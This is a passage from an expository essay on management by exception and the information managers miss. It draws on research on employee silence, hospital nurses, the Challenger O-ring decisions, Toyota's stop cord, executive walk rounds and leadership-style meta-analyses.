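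Gorry and Scott Morton found that almost all MIS work had gone into structured problems, mainly the control of specific tasks, while most of senior managers' important decisions were unstructured. They also doubted that adding up detailed operating records would help much with strategy, which depends heavily on forecasts and information from outside the firm. In a laboratory test with MBA students, *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework* found firm support for the claim that different types of system need different information. However, the students' ability to recognize these differences depended partly on how the experimenters presented the information.

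The boundary between the two columns moves as people learn to write better rules. Well-paid middle managers had once reordered stock, and Gorry and Scott Morton thought a formula now did it better on average for standard items. But a program can apply a correct formula wrongly, as in Ackoff's case, and a firm that no longer employs the middle manager may have nobody who would notice.

### What dashboards and alerts changed

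Firms did not begin to build similar systems widely until the 1990s. Haigh describes software that combined a company's finance, personnel, sales and logistics records, and "data warehouses" that let managers search them. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (2017), Lyytinen and Grover reassessed Ackoff's five points half a century later and estimated that the $2 million system in his case would by then cost at most $2,000. Managers could largely filter and combine data from the whole firm, so a dashboard could replace the 600-page printout and an alert could arrive within seconds.

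Lyytinen and Grover argue that managers now find it harder to discover which data matter. They give the example of a shop that ranks its products by profit and drops those that consistently lose money. The British supermarket chain Tesco kept one loss-making loaf of bread after finding that it attracted very profitable customers. An alert for loss-making products would have correctly flagged the bread but missed its value to the business. To find that value, someone had to compare what the same customers bought across many products, most of which would not have triggered an alert.

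They advise collecting data widely, because nobody can tell in advance what will prove useful. Ackoff would probably have worried about the extra reading. But his stock-control case supports keeping routine records, because he used old daily reports that nobody had considered important to find the fault.

Lyytinen and Grover disagree with Ackoff most about whether managers must understand their systems. They think most systems have become too complex for this. At Heathrow Airport, for example, a system uses several models to make hundreds of decisions about gates, refuelling and crews. In a large call centre, software may move telephone lines between groups of staff as the number and type of calls change. The manager may not understand the model but can use data to judge whether it works efficiently. Lyytinen and Grover want managers to examine a system's results and question the business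 assumptions behind it.

Ackoff did much the same when he plotted stock levels without reading the program. The division had those results for about a year, but still asked for a bigger computer. The excess cost became clear only when Ackoff compared the system with the manual one. A call-centre manager needs to make a similar comparison, perhaps by leaving some lines under the old rules. Lyytinen and Grover recommend such experiments, which are much cheaper now than in 1967.

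A computer could also easily run Ackoff's check on nuts and bolts by comparing the withdrawals every night and sending an alert whenever they differed. Someone who knew that the parts belonged together would still have to think of the rule. The alert would not show whether the program had miscounted or the storeroom staff had taken parts without recording them.

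## Problems that subordinates do not report

A computer can compare only the figures it receives, and many problems are never recorded. Suppose a van at one of the delivery firm's depots has worn brakes. The driver may not notice, because they have worn slowly. He may notice and say nothing, because the depot head dislikes bad news. Or he may top up the brake fluid himself every morning. He does not lie in any of these cases, unlike the officers and managers who falsified reports for a reward. The manager of the twenty depots hears nothing in all three cases, but the remedies differ. For example, a promise not to punish drivers who complain would not help if the driver has not noticed the problem.

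### Why people keep quiet about bad news

In 1962 William Read published a study of 52 pairs of superiors and subordinates at three companies. He asked both members of each pair about problems in the subordinate's job and treated disagreement as a sign that the subordinate had not passed on what he knew. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two tended to agree, especially if he did not trust his superior. Some of the disagreement may have come from superiors who did not listen. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) calls the later evidence inconsistent but accepts that ambition and distrust seem to make people filter what they report.

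People also hesitate to pass on bad news when they have no career at stake. In a 1970 experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser, participants learned that a stranger should call home about very good or very bad news. They were more likely to tell him which kind it was when it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, the design was meant to exclude other influences, such as an expected punishment or an existing relationship with the recipient.

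In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in five European cities as if they had been lost. People forwarded more good-news cards than bad-news cards, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. They had nothing to fear from a recipient they would never meet. A later experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, suggests that messengers are privately afraid of distressing the recipient. If so, a firm that stops punishing bad news will remove only part of the reluctance to report it.

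People have further reasons to keep quiet when their superior controls their pay and promotion. Milliken and her colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees, and 34 of them had at some time felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half were generally comfortable speaking up. They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, followed closely by problems with how the organisation worked. One man said that when his colleagues saw holes in the research process, they generally said nothing to the project directors. The employees most often said they kept quiet because they feared getting a bad name and damaging relationships they valued.

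The interviewees were part-time MBA students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up, so the 85% may not apply to other workers. Several said they could discuss a particular task or project with their superiors, but not the organisation's more general problems. A superior who relies on exception reports might therefore learn that a job is late but not that the schedule is impossible.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, examine why whole workforces keep quiet. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the paper, they trace this silence to managers who fear criticism from subordinates and who believe that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that agreement is healthy. Such managers seldom ask for feedback and resist it when it comes. Employees talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless. If someone criticises a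 plan and later misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if they are unrelated. Senior managers then mistake the silence for agreement. Management by exception makes this mistake easier to make, because a superior also hears nothing when the work is going well.

The paper assembles this theory from earlier research and does not test it. *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (Tourish and Robson, 2003) provides some support. It found that senior managers received little informal feedback, and that what they did receive was too positive. The managers overestimated how much feedback they received, discouraged criticism, and were unwilling to consider that anyone might be distorting what they heard.

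The meta-analysis *When Is Silence Golden*, which pooled 168 samples covering 63,134 employees, suggests that what makes people speak up more does not necessarily make them keep quiet less. Autonomy and similar encouragements accounted for much of the explained variation in speaking up. Conditions that hold people back accounted for much of the explained variation in silence. One such condition is a lack of psychological safety (the belief that one can raise a problem without punishment or embarrassment). A depot head who gives his drivers more freedom could therefore receive plenty of ideas for better routes without being told about faulty brakes.

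### Problems that nurses fixed for themselves

A subordinate who is not afraid may still see no reason to report a problem he has already dealt with. Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and interviewed twelve nurses. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems that interrupted a nurse's work, such as missing medicines, broken equipment or the wrong supplies. The other 28 were errors.

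In one case, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen. She took some from another unit, with several extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit may have run short, and whoever supplied the linen did not learn of the shortage. The nurses dealt with 93% of problems this way, getting what they needed and carrying on. Only 7% of responses drew attention to the problem, which Tucker and Edmondson counted as a step towards removing its cause, even if the nurse only made a telephone call. A nurse met five or six problems in an eight-hour shift, so at this rate she drew attention to one every two or three shifts.

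The true share of problems reported could be somewhat higher if nurses raised some after the observer had left, or lower if they reported more than usual while being watched. One small hospital accounted for a third of the hours. But Tucker and Edmondson looked for hospitals known for excellent nursing and saw much the same pattern at all nine, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation.

They think problems stayed hidden because of qualities that hospitals valued. Nurses took pride in coping, had little spare time, and worked without a manager close by. Most of those interviewed thought their manager expected them to handle daily disruptions alone. One said her manager would answer a small problem with "Solve it yourself." When nurses needed help, they often asked someone they knew well instead of the person best placed to correct the cause, partly to protect their reputation for competence.

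These nurses solved common problems themselves, as they should under Garicano's model. In that model a solved problem is finished, but the linen could run out again the next night. Coping with such failures took an average of 33 minutes per shift. On a ward with twenty nursing shifts a day, that would add up to 11 hours a day, yet no single incident would be large enough to cross a threshold.

Tucker and Edmondson also argue that constantly patching problems wears nurses out and makes them less willing to investigate the causes. A later meta-analysis, *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (2025), fits this argument because it found that burnout was more strongly associated with silence than with speaking up. The association could also arise because keeping quiet is exhausting.

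The 28 errors were harder to report, because people do not recognize an error while they are making it. One nurse forgot to give a patient his medicines for a whole shift. She could not have told her manager about it during the shift, however approachable the manager was.

### How damage to the Challenger's seals became normal

People can also recognise a problem at first and gradually stop seeing it as one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. A pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and the designers had not expected gas to damage them. But after the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded an O-ring.

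In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, came to accept the erosion. They concluded from tests and calculations that a ring could lose far more material and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first failed. They therefore classified the damage as an acceptable risk. When erosion appeared again, it was within the range they had calculated, so they treated it as expected. In 1985 gas got past the first ring on one flight, and on another it burned through the first ring and damaged the second. After further analysis, the engineers accepted this too.

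Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before. Engineers reported much of the damage to their superiors but concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly, so NASA in effect came to treat the exception as the standard. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. Emerson had made a similar objection to clerks who judged a repair cost by the previous one.

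On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joint on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged them, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then talked privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat". They reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections, and the NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the dispute.

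Vaughan argues that the managers broke no rules that night. NASA's procedures required measurements, and the engineers had little more than a suspicion about the cold. Other accounts put more weight on pressure. The commission's 1986 report concluded that Thiokol's management changed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, took a similar view in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009). The sociologist Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan's cultural explanation plays down the power managers had over engineers.

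Pressure, the critics' explanation, accounts better for the evening before the Challenger launch, because the engineers plainly did not regard launching in such cold as normal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned his management in writing six months earlier that the seals could cause loss of life. Pressure explains less well why so many reviews since 1981 had accepted the seal erosion, often on the advice of the same engineers.

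The commission also found that some decisions were not reported at all. In July 1985 NASA's booster manager made the seals a formal constraint on launching, then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The two senior officials above him in the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

Even the engineers' warning about the cold looked weaker than it should have, because the discussion concentrated on the flights with damaged rings. One of these had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, which suggested no clear link with temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights:

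| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with damaged rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

The four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. If cold had made no difference, the chance of this would have been less than 1 in 200. Most of the evidence was in the flights without damage, which a list of exceptions leaves out.

### What has raised reporting

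In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their own company, which warned its pilots, but nobody had a way to warn the rest of the industry.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a scheme for reporting near misses. It soon decided that pilots would trust the scheme more if their regulator did not receive the reports, so NASA began collecting them in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

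Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have since sent in well over a million reports. This is good evidence that people will describe their own mistakes when doing so protects them. It is harder to show that the scheme made flying safer, because aircraft, training and warning equipment improved over the same decades. The reports also cannot show how common a danger is. If pilots report 100 confusing runway signs one year and 200 the next, the signs may have become worse, or the share of pilots who report may have risen from 10% to 20%.

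Edmondson's 1996 study of medication errors found that hospital units whose nurses thought more highly of their managers had higher recorded error rates, apparently because their staff were more willing to discuss mistakes. A hospital director who treated a high error count as an exception would have first investigated some of the units with the most highly rated managers.

The evidence on changing a workplace's climate is weaker than the amount of research might suggest. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, pooled 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people, but a survey that measures psychological safety and openness at the same time cannot show which caused the other. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers be available on every shift, admit their own errors and act on what nurses tell them. They observed that managers who were present heard about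 more problems, but did not test the whole programme. Hospital schemes to encourage speaking up have generally had disappointing results.

Protection also helps people only if they think they have something to report. NASA set up a confidential reporting system for its own staff and contractors in 1987, after the loss of Challenger. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and managers had come to treat these strikes as a maintenance matter.

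## Going to see the work in person

People do not report what no longer looks like a problem to them. To find out about it, a superior has to look at ordinary work himself, including work that has crossed no threshold for reporting. The manager of the twenty depots might ride in a van one morning and hear the brakes grind. Alfred Sloan similarly learned from car dealers what his reports left out. Toyota made such visits a normal part of running a factory, and American companies and hospitals later tried their own versions.

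### What Taiichi Ohno saw

Taiichi Ohno was the engineer who did most to develop Toyota's production system. *Taiichi Ohnos Workplace Management* (Ohno, 2013) describes a young worker who drilled holes in metal bars just after the Second World War. The factory needed 80 pieces a day and he made 80 in a seven-hour shift, so he would not have appeared in an exception report.

Ohno watched the worker and asked how long one hole took. The worker said thirty seconds, so 80 holes should have taken 40 minutes. He spent much of the rest of the day on sharpening. Because he fed the drill by hand, it got hot and went blunt after about three holes, and he then joined a queue of five or six men at the grindstone. Automatic feed was slower, at 40 seconds a hole, but the factory needed only one hole about every five minutes. The drill could cool between holes, and with cutting fluid it would last for 30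 to 50 holes.

The worker had no reason to report the queue, because he believed he was working hard and everyone around him worked the same way. In another of Ohno's stories, a woman who inspected parts in batches insisted that this was faster than checking them one at a time. After trying it one at a time for a day, she found that she could finish in regular hours what had required overtime. Ohno admits that such a change reduces a worker's income, which gives workers a good reason not to suggest it.

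Ohno also wanted managers to check their own ideas. He thought people were wrong about half the time, and that whoever gave an instruction should see the result in person and admit any mistake on the spot. An exception report would probably make a bad instruction look like poor work by the subordinate who followed it.

These are Ohno's own stories, and he turns out to be right in both. They explain his method better than they prove it.

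Taiichi Ohno trained managers by drawing a chalk circle on the factory floor and making them stand in it. Jose (2022) quotes Teruyuki Minoura, who later ran Toyota's manufacturing in North America, recalling that he stood in one all day at a bottleneck and asked why over and over. Roser (2015), in *Taiichi Ohno's Chalk Circle in the Office*, suggests that it took so long because someone who watches for 15 to 30 minutes learns the order of the steps but not the difficulties, and his solutions may make things worse. Over a shift of four to eight hours, he starts to see how the work varies. Patterns emerge only after several days, and usually only the operators can spend that long there. These are one practitioner's rules of thumb, but they suggest that executives' visits to hospital wards, which often last less than an hour, may be too short to show how the work varies.

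Ohno told managers to ask "why?" five times about a problem. Gemba Academy's *Taiichi Ohno* quotes him as calling this easy to say and hard to do. In his example, a machine stopped because an overload had blown a fuse. The overload came from a bearing that lacked oil, because the pump was not drawing enough. The pump was failing because its shaft was worn, and the shaft had worn because there was no filter to keep out metal scraps. A mechanic who asked only once would replace the fuse, and the machine would soon stop again. Nurses who borrow linen from another ward also get back to work without fixing the cause of the shortage.

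### The stop cord

A manager cannot stand beside every worker, so Toyota also relied on workers to signal problems. On its assembly lines, a worker who notices something wrong pulls a cord, which lights up a board and calls the team leader. If the two cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that workstation, the line stops. In *Toyota Production System*, an earlier book quoted in *Remembering What Ohno and Shingo Said*, Ohno tells workers to stop production "if any abnormality appears".

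Steven Spear and Kent Bowen, who studied Toyota and other manufacturers for four years in the 1990s, described a worker with 55 seconds to install a car seat in seven steps. He should finish the fourth step after 31 seconds. If he is still on it after 40, something is wrong, and he should ask for help. Someone must then come and deal with the problem within the same 55 seconds.

This is also management by exception, but the threshold is a delay of a few seconds rather than the depot manager's $10,000. Help arrives before the worker has started on many more cars, whereas a monthly report might reach the manager weeks after the event.

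The worker must also be able to signal without being punished for it. *The Birth of Lean* (Shimokawa and Fujimoto, 2009), a collection of talks by people who built the system, includes the advice that an exhausted worker should stop the line. His colleagues can then look for a better posture or a better rotation of jobs. If the factory blamed him for the lost output, he would keep going. According to the same talk, some work, such as painting, cannot stop in this way and needs other signals.

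Toyota lowered the threshold further by removing spare parts. Michikazu Tanaka, a production manager at the car maker Daihatsu, recalled that when Ohno first toured the plant in 1967, he kept telling Tanaka that there were too many parts along the line to improve anything. If a workstation uses 60 parts an hour and has 120 in reserve, the machine that supplies it can be down for almost two hours before anyone at the workstation notices. With ten parts in reserve, they notice in ten minutes. Spare stock hides problems much as budgetary slack does, although it also keeps the factory running while someone repairs the machine.

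Ohno accepted the loss from stopping production. According to Jagger's notes on Ohno's book, *Taiichi Ohno's workplace management*, he thought the loss forced people to work out how to prevent the next stop.

A fast response also needs many team leaders. Suppose each worker pulls the cord on one car in twenty, and each problem takes the leader as long as a worker spends on one car. By Garicano's formula, which includes the leader's total working time but not the time spent waiting for him, one leader could serve up to 20 workers. But when one of the 20 pulls the cord, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 also has a problem with his current car, so somebody has to wait. With a team of five, the chance is 19%.

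The cord also depends on workers recognising problems. The young man with the drill thought his day was going well, so he would never have pulled it, and someone still had to go and watch him to see what was wrong.

### Walking around at Hewlett-Packard

Managers at Hewlett-Packard, an American electronics company, walked around the workplace and talked to employees without waiting for a report or a scheduled meeting. Tom Peters and Robert Waterman made "management by walking around" famous in their 1982 bestseller *In Search of Excellence*. They had chosen companies that were already successful, so the book could not show whether the practice contributed to that success or was just as common at failing companies.

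David Packard, one of the founders, thought the practice worked because managers listened well and took part willingly, and because employees felt comfortable raising concerns (1995 account, summarised in Tucker and Singer, *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, 2013). If he was right, a company whose employees are afraid to speak cannot solve that problem just by sending managers to visit them.

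### A randomized trial in American hospitals

Anita Tucker, who had earlier watched nurses work around problems, and Sara Singer tested management by walking around in a study published in 2015. They began with 92 randomly selected American hospitals and chose 24 at random for an 18-month programme starting in January 2005, leaving the other 68 as a comparison group. Twenty hospitals completed the programme, and 48 of the comparison hospitals completed the final survey.

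In each work area, such as an emergency department or an intensive care unit, the programme was supposed to run as follows:

1. Four senior managers, such as the chief executive and the head of nursing, each spent between 30 minutes and two hours watching a different person or process.
2. Senior managers held an open meeting there about safety.
3. Managers and selected staff met to compile the problems, decide what to do and assign responsibility.
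4. The hospital acted on the problems it had selected and told the staff what had changed.

One cycle took about three months, and the managers then moved to another work area. Before and after the programme, nurses rated four statements about whether quality and safety were improving, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Work areas | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the programme | 56 | 3.78 | 3.69 |
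| Without it | 138 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Tucker and Singer estimated that the programme lowered ratings by a statistically significant 0.17 points, after allowing for differences such as hospital size and low starting scores. Poor attendance probably doesn't explain the drop, since 91% of the areas received at least one visit. Areas with more visits did no better than those with fewer.

The managers' actions after the visits seem to have mattered more. In one surgical and medical ward, nurses pointed out that the medication room was too small for two people to prepare medicines at once. Managers discussed the problem with them and moved the work to a larger room, and the ward's rating rose from 3.6 to 4.7. The chief operating officer said it was "a little thing" until you saw the nurses doing it. In an emergency department at another hospital, staff complained of long waits for laboratory results.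 The manager spent the whole safety meeting asking staff to rank their problems, and the department solved none of the problems. Its rating fell from 4.4 to 3.0.

The ranking multiplied each problem's severity by its frequency so that a hospital could concentrate on the problems with the highest scores. In effect, this reintroduced an exception threshold, now applied to what managers had just seen in person. Solving more of the top-ranked problems brought no detectable benefit, but most areas had solved nearly all of theirs, so there was little difference between areas to measure.

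Ratings improved more in areas where a larger share of the solved problems had been easy, and where senior managers took responsibility for a larger share of the problems. A typical difference between areas (one standard deviation) was associated with about 0.27 points more improvement for the share of easy problems and 0.18 for the share senior managers took on. Tucker and Singer report much larger figures in their text, 1.0 and 0.79, but their regressions imply gains of that size only when the share rises from none of the problems to all of them.

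The evidence for these conditions is weaker than the evidence for the average result, because Tucker and Singer did not assign them at random. A well-run ward, for example, may both solve small problems quickly and improve for other reasons. The finding about easy problems also comes from only 24 work areas in eight hospitals.

The trial also measured nurses' opinions. The hospitals would not share their records of safety incidents, so the trial cannot show whether patients came to more harm. Nurses who had just spent months discussing hazards may have judged their ward more harshly even if it was no less safe. A safety officer at one hospital said, plausibly, that the programme made people more aware of problems and became "a bone of contention" if they then saw no solutions.

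### Other studies of executive visits

An earlier randomized trial also found no overall benefit. Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, assigned 11 units of a Houston hospital to receive three executive visits and compared them with 12 others. Afterwards, nurses' average safety climate scores were almost identical, at 78.3 and 77.9 out of 100. Among nurses who had taken part in a visit, 73% gave positive answers overall, compared with 53% of those in the other units who had not. But the trial did not assign individual nurses to take part. Those who attended were working in the daytime, free to leave their patients and willing to talk to an executive, and they may have been more positive to begin with.

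Most published reports are more favourable. *The evolving literature on safety WalkRounds* (Singer and Tucker, 2014) reviewed 43 studies and found that 33 reported benefits, but most described one hospital or a few that had chosen to hold the visits. A hospital whose programme collapses after two months is unlikely to publish an article about it. *Impact of leadership walkarounds on operational, cultural and clinical outcomes* (Foster and Mazur, 2023) reviewed twelve studies. Eleven measured effects on operations or culture and only one measured clinical results, according to AONL's *Leadership walkarounds improve operational, cultural outcomes*.

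*Changes in Patient Safety Culture Alongside Leadership WalkRounds in Shaqra General Hospital* (Almohanna and Alharbi, 2026) reports that 27 visits in six months at the Saudi hospital produced a list of 140 safety issues. Positive answers in a staff survey rose from 69% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. However, the hospital also gained accreditation and started another safety programme between the surveys, and far more of its staff answered the second one. The figures therefore cannot show how much the visits improved the safety culture.

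### Why a visit can mislead

Visitors may see work that people have prepared for them. The Houston executives scheduled their visits in advance with the unit managers. At the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, leaders' visits have a monthly theme, and the themes in 2025 included empathy. *Keeping a pulse* explains that units receive a presentation template beforehand so they can add local details. This can improve the conversation about the theme, but it makes the visit less likely to reveal a problem that nobody thought to include, such as a broken machine.

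A visit can also change the work. Martinez-Jerez, Casas-Arce and Moran (2019), in *Motivating through Managing by Walking Around*, varied a senior manager's visits to the branches of a Latin American bank and found that the visits raised sales productivity by 10%. A manager who judged the branches by what he saw on a visit would therefore overestimate their normal effort.

Staff may also see a visit as an inspection of their own conduct. Dixon-Woods, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Walkrounds in practice*, concluded from 82 interviews in the English health service that hospitals which widened the visits to collect more information risked turning them into surveillance. This could alienate staff and give executives unreliable information. One emergency department in Tucker and Singer's trial fits this description. Thirteen of its 22 recorded problems were faults managers had found in staff,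 such as not washing their hands, and nine of the solutions were to "educate staff". Its rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9.

Asking people about their problems also raises hopes that the organisation may disappoint. *Successfully implementing Safety WalkRounds* (Singer, 2018) recommends thanking staff publicly for raising concerns, following up on them and including middle managers instead of going around them. Singer warns against treating this as a recipe. A survey had found a better safety culture where staff heard what came of the visits, but such feedback may just be a sign of an organisation that already solves its problems. Idaho State University's *Study by ISU professors highlights possible pitfalls of popular management practice* describes a theoretical paper which argues that walking around quickly loses its value when it is compulsory for managers and employees.

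Finally, a visit covers only a small, non-random part of the work. Staff on these hospital visits most often mention equipment, supplies and buildings. Singer and Tucker found that staff less often raise the communication problems that commonly contribute to medical errors, perhaps because it is easier to complain about equipment than about a surgeon who is present. They also summarise a study of three hospitals in which the checklists for safety visits included fewer than half of the dangers that intensive care nurses described in group discussions.

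### Fifty random checks

Random inspection of ordinary work avoids some of these problems. Suppose the delivery firm has 1,000 vans, 50 at each depot, and 2% of them have faulty brakes that nobody has reported. A mechanic tests 50 vans picked at random from the whole firm. Each has a 98% chance of being sound, so the probability of finding at least one faulty van is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

The mechanic would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no faults. Fifty sound vans would not prove that the fleet was safe, since even with a fault rate of almost 6%, he would find no faults one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault when the rate is 2%, he would have to test about 150 vans.

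Visiting only one depot can make the manager much less likely to find a fault. Suppose all 20 faulty vans belong to the same depot, perhaps because its garage buys poor brake pads. If the manager picks a depot at random and has all 50 of its vans tested, he has a 5% chance of finding a fault. Testing 50 vans from across the firm still gives him about a 64% chance. It also gives a depot head less opportunity to prepare, provided he doesn't learn which vans the mechanic wants until the mechanic arrives.

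But the mechanic finds bad brakes because someone told him to test them. Checking a random sample of Ohno's drilled bars would have shown whether the holes were the right size, but not that there was a queue at the grindstone. A manager could combine the two methods by choosing the depot and day of his visit at random and staying long enough to notice something he had not thought to check.

Random checks also give him evidence of faults that exception reports miss. If 300 checks of vans that nobody has reported find six with bad brakes, he can estimate that about 2% of the unreported vans are dangerous. He can then decide whether to make drivers report smaller faults or to have every van's brakes tested more often.

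## Active and passive management by exception in leadership research

Psychologists who study leadership distinguish between active and passive management by exception. An active manager looks for problems, for example by having vans tested at random. A passive manager waits for a driver to complain, and may hear of a problem only when the brakes are close to failing. Since the 1980s, these psychologists have asked employees how often their leaders behave in each way, and compared the answers with satisfaction, performance, stress and accidents.

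### How Bernard Bass turned the principle into a style

By the middle of the twentieth century, critics had questioned whether leaders' traits could explain leadership. This prompted researchers to study how leaders behave (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2011). In 1985 the American psychologist Bernard Bass published one of the most influential theories of this kind. He distinguished transactional leaders, who offer followers something in exchange for their work, from transformational leaders, who inspire followers to look beyond their own interests, and he thought the best leaders did both.

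In leadership research, management by exception became part of transactional leadership. When Bass analysed followers' ratings of their leaders, the transactional statements fell into two groups. One group concerned rewards for good work. Bass first called the other group "contingent aversive reinforcement", meaning unpleasant consequences for falling short, and later renamed it management by exception. Taylor had recommended the exception principle because it saved the manager's time, but Bass's original term described the effect on the subordinate.

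Bass (1999), in *Two Decades of Research and Development in Transformational Leadership*, recalls that several studies between 1987 and 1990 supported further dividing management by exception into active and passive forms. The Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, which Bass developed with Bruce Avolio, measures the two separately. Followers rate how often statements about their leader are true. The table paraphrases some of these statements, drawing on Bass and on a summary by Mathieu and Gilbreath (2024) in *The harmful side of absent leaders*.

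| Style | What the leader does | Typical statements, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent reward | Agrees what followers must do and rewards them for it | Makes clear what I will get for reaching a target; shows satisfaction when I do |
| Active management by exception | Watches for departures from standards and corrects them | Keeps track of mistakes; points out where I fell short |
| Passive management by exception | Waits for a problem before acting | Gets involved only once a problem is serious |
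| Absent (laissez-faire) leadership | Avoids acting at all | Is missing when I need help; puts off answering urgent questions |

Early versions of the questionnaire also treated letting followers decide matters they knew best as absent leadership. The standard version no longer includes such statements, because a leader can delegate for good reasons and stay interested in the result. Followers may still find it hard to tell this kind of delegation from absence. If a depot at the delivery firm stays within its budget for two years, the manager has no reason to telephone its head, who may well rate him as absent even though he reads the exception report every month.

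The active and passive forms are also harder to separate than the table suggests. Bass defines active leaders as those who monitor performance and correct followers who fail to meet standards. That describes the depot manager, whose clerk compares spending with the budget every month. But *Leading for Safety* (Mattson Molnar, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) defines active leaders as those who step in before serious problems occur, and passive leaders as those who act only after a mistake. The depot manager looks passive under this definition, because the clerk reports overspending only after the money has been spent. A team leader at Toyota is also hard to classify, because he seems passive in waiting for a worker to pull the cord but arrives within a minute.

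The questionnaire also separates the good and bad results that Taylor's principle covered together. Its statements about management by exception concern only mistakes and failures, and praise counts as contingent reward.

### Judge and Piccolo's meta-analysis

In 2004 Timothy Judge and Ronald Piccolo combined 626 correlations from 87 sources to see how each style was related to outcomes such as followers' satisfaction and leaders' performance. The last column of the table uses their averages to estimate how many of 100 leaders who use a style more than the median leader does would also have better results than the median leader, assuming that both measures follow a normal distribution. If a style made no difference, the number would be 50.

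| Style | Average correlation with outcomes | Leaders with better results, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformational | 0.44 | 65 |
| Contingent reward | 0.39 | 63 |
| Active management by exception | 0.15 | 55 |
| Passive management by exception | −0.18 | 44 |
| Absent leadership | −0.37 | 38 |

Active management by exception accounts for only about 2% of the variation in outcomes, and the passive form for about 3%. These averages are a rough guide, because Judge and Piccolo found that the results for both forms varied by outcome. Bass cites an earlier meta-analysis, Lowe, Kroeck and Sivasubramaniam's *Effectiveness Correlates of Transformational and Transactional Leadership* (1996), as evidence that management by exception ranges from slightly effective to slightly ineffective, depending on the situation.

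Bass and Avolio also ran a training programme for executives and community leaders. Follow-ups six months to two years later suggested modest improvements in transformational leadership, usually along with less management by exception. The correlations give some reason to discourage managers from waiting for problems, but hardly any to discourage them from looking for problems.

### Do the ratings measure what leaders do?

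Van Knippenberg and Sitkin (2013), in *A Critical Assessment of Charismatic—Transformational Leadership Research*, argued that researchers should abandon the concept of transformational leadership. They complained that nobody had defined it clearly or explained how its parts fit together, so in practice it meant whatever the questionnaire measured. Researchers also described it partly by its effects, such as followers' pride and trust, so a leader who inspires trust will seem effective by definition.

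Their criticism did not target management by exception, whose statements mostly describe behaviour, but the passive form has a similar flaw. Followers can see a leader wait until a problem becomes serious only if their team has serious problems, so a very good team may give its leader a low score for passivity however he would behave in a crisis. This could explain some of the negative correlation.

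Followers often rate both the leader and the outcome, so their general opinion of the leader can affect both ratings. If liking the leader correlates at 0.4 with each rating, the two ratings will correlate at 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) even if the leader's style has no effect on the outcome. That is about as large as the correlations for management by exception. Judge and Piccolo's results give reason to suspect such an influence, because ratings of transformational leadership correlated at 0.80 with ratings of contingent reward, although the theory treats them as different kinds of leadership.

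The finding for transformational leadership held up in studies that took the two ratings from different sources or at different times, so raters' general opinion of the leader probably does not explain the whole correlation of 0.44. The correlations for management by exception are much smaller, so a similar amount of error would matter more, and Bass admitted that the scale for the active form was sometimes less reliable than he wanted.

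Bass defended a distinction between charisma and inspiration that his questionnaire had repeatedly failed to detect. He did so by repeating a warning against "McNamara's Fallacy", the mistake of concluding that something hard to measure doesn't exist. He thought the name probably came from the body counts in Vietnam.

The Leadership Quarterly's 2020 call for papers, *Beyond the ritualized use of questionnaires*, objected that real actions have consequences and questionnaire answers do not, and urged researchers to study actual behaviour. Bass describes one such experiment, in which trained leaders sent standard messages to groups of students working on linked computers. Leaders who offered rewards got more suggestions, while transformational leaders got better reports. The experiment did not include management by exception, but a similar one could compare leaders who check work continuously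 with leaders who wait for trouble.

### Passive leaders and stress

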